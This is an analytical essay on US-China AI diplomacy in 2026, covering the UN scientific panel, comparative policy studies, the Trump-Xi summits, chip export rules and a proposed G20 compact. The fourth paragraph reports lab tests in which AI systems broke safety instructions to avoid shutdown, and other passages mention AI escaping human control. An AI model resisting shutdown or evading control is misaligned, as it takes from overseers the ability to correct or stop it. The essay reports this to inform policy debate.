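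The UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She objected to the UN's role, and the panel had not yet made any findings for her to dispute.

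Other governments had narrower complaints. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his links to Russian institutions. China asked the panel to prioritize helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, which could give Beijing a reason to doubt the panel's independence.

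In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

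The panel's central warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with fast-growing AI abilities, a gap it thought "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also described an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

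Two Americans and two Chinese scientists sit on the panel, so its report is probably the closest thing yet to a joint American and Chinese assessment. But all members serve in a personal capacity and claim only a broad consensus. The report's summary gives no probability of catastrophe, no date and no danger point, and the panel's mandate keeps it from recommending policies. A government could therefore accept the whole summary and still not know how much restraint the evidence justifies.

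Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the warning prominently. Its article *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The coverage shows that Beijing was content for people to read the warning, but not that the warning had changed any Chinese plan. By December, the panel's preliminary report had been out for only five months. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York that May.

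### How far American and Chinese documents agree

China and the United States already describe many AI risks in similar terms. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. Bilingual researchers went through government policies, company papers and proposed laws line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two authors then independently judged how closely the countries agreed on each topic.

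| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in new conditions or that nobody can explain | Testing models; outside audits; licensing; labelling AI-made content |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; limits on inputs |

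The countries agreed more on the risks than on how to respond to them. Agreement was weak on some topics, including risk assessment and disclosure, which a shared forecast would depend on most.

Even where American and Chinese documents moderately agreed, they could still differ greatly. American documents treated chemical and biological weapons as a threat to national security. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but listed this under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-designed weapons, but a later draft did not. Chinese documents showed some concern about AI copying itself or escaping human control, but American documents discussed these risks far more.

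The study's American and Chinese passages also came from different kinds of authors. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and many of those were from President Biden's now-revoked order on AI. Nearly half of the 241 Chinese passages came from companies. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often their coders agreed, so the boundary between moderate and weak is uncertain.

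Chinese documents have since moved closer to the American discussion of extreme risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That September a national standards committee warned, in the second version of its AI safety framework, that AI could spread knowledge of weapons of mass destruction and escape human control. The American government was moving the other way. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". So the two countries' official language may have been further apart in 2026 than the study suggests, even though Chinese experts had come to share more of American experts' fears.

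### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but formal talks then lapsed. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue under Trump. In July, a Chinese spokesman said Beijing was ready to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to the Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

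The leaders met again in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", while Chinese officials continued to say "AI", so the dialogue's name does not mean that either government expects AI to surpass people.

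Both governments confirmed the incident channel in written statements, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), when China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, summed up the visit for reporters, he mentioned dialogue and preventing misuse but not the channel. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

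The channel would be most useful if one country had to decide whether a cyberattack from the other was deliberate or the work of an AI system that was out of control. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that an attack from China was an accident. If Beijing would call to say it was an accident whether or not that was true, Washington learns nothing from the call. But if Beijing also hands over the kind of computer records it could produce after 80% of accidents and only 10% of deliberate attacks, the chance of an accident rises to 77%. Agreeing in advance on which records to share would therefore matter more than setting up the channel.

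The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. A month earlier, Wang had proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump was therefore turning down something close to a standing Chinese offer.

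The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would fall under the first phrase but probably not the second. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which may be the same pledge described differently.

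| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides agreed | What one side said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To start government talks on AI | China: the leaders had reached an "important consensus" |
| Washington, September | An incident channel, and a dialogue to meet by November | Xi: AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | By Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions | Xi: coordinate on safety. Trump: no global rules |

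Only the military pledge counts as restraint, because the other agreements set no limits. The pledge extends the two countries' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but neither government can easily check whether a human took part in the other's decisions. It would not slow AI development in either country. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint risk assessment.

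### The chip rule that took effect the same day

A new American rule on AI chips came into force on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad, which let them use American technology without importing it. The Business Times reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

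The most concrete new limit on AI that week was therefore one the United States imposed on China. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. A government that believes both things has less reason to accept a freeze.

Chinese officials objected to that approach in general terms. In September Wang had said that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Xi had told Trump that the countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). These principles also benefit China, which is behind and so loses less by renouncing a decisive lead.

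The rule didn't end the talks. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), a report for Singapore's Straits Times. The remark is encouraging for the next meeting, due in Miami in mid-December, but less so for an agreement that would have to last after both men leave office.

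### What moved the two governments

The timing gives little reason to think the assessments started the talks. In February 2026 the United States declined to back one assessment and voted against the UN panel preparing the other. Three months later it agreed to talk to China about AI. The panel's report came out in July, after that agreement. China supported the panel but had been calling for international rules on AI since 2023, before either body had published anything.

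A demonstration of what AI could do fits the dates better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Bloomberg reported that Bessent and the head of the US Federal Reserve called in bank executives that month to discuss the danger. Bessent also worked on the American response to China. In September he concentrated on the incident channel in his meetings with Chinese officials, and in November he again spoke of cyberattacks.

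The timing is suggestive, but a gap of one month between two events is weak evidence that the first caused the second. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that specialists had expected for months that AI safety would come up in Beijing, so the subject may have been on the agenda before Mythos appeared. The same fear of cyberattacks supported the case for keeping chips from China. If Mythos influenced Washington, it seems to have encouraged it both to talk to China and to try harder to stay ahead.

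Chinese commentators argued instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). Those partnerships cannot explain an agreement made in May, though they might have made Washington more eager for talks by September. The explanation is also flattering to China and hard to reconcile with Bessent's confidence that China was far behind.

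Appeals from AI companies probably came too late to prompt the talks. The heads of the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September, but journalists had reported plans for that month's meeting by 21 July. The appeals may have strengthened the case for the incident channel, but they did not persuade Trump to accept global rules.

Trade better explains when the leaders met than why they discussed AI. Each summit also dealt with tariffs, farm goods or energy, and both governments wanted to extend a truce in their trade war. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, said that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips. But a dialogue that commits neither side to anything is also easy to announce, and it lets both leaders show progress on a difficult subject.

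These causes probably worked together. Trade diplomacy brought the leaders together, and visible advances in AI, especially in hacking, made the subject hard to leave off the agenda. The assessments may have had a slower influence, by giving officials a common vocabulary or persuading the scientists who advise them. Nobody outside the two governments can rule this out, because the briefing papers are secret. Nobody can know, either, how the talks would have gone without the two assessments.

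The UN panel's influence would be fairly easy to recognise if, for example, the two governments cited its findings in a joint statement, asked it to settle a disputed question, or adopted one of its measurements as the trigger for using the incident channel. They don't seem to have done any of this publicly by early December.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an agreement that would oblige governments to share more of the evidence. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for everyone's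 benefit.

The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus. Human control should be the easiest part to agree on, since Xi has endorsed it repeatedly and Trump has apparently accepted a version for military decisions. Disclosure would improve a shared forecast more, because forecasters could learn how often and how seriously AI systems fail. But Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak agreement on disclosure in 2024, and companies and governments have had more to hide since then.

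Countries sharing incident reports would also need a common definition of an incident and a way to check the reports. If one country reported 40 incidents and the other five, the first country's systems might be more dangerous, or its reporting might be more honest. A government that expected its rival to use a high figure against it would have a reason to report fewer incidents. Independent checks could reduce this problem, but they would require access that the United States and China have so far not given each other.

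Recent summits suggest that getting the United States and China to sign the same statement will be difficult. Both signed at Bletchley in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States joined the governments' statement on severe risks, but China did not. In Paris in 2025, China signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused.
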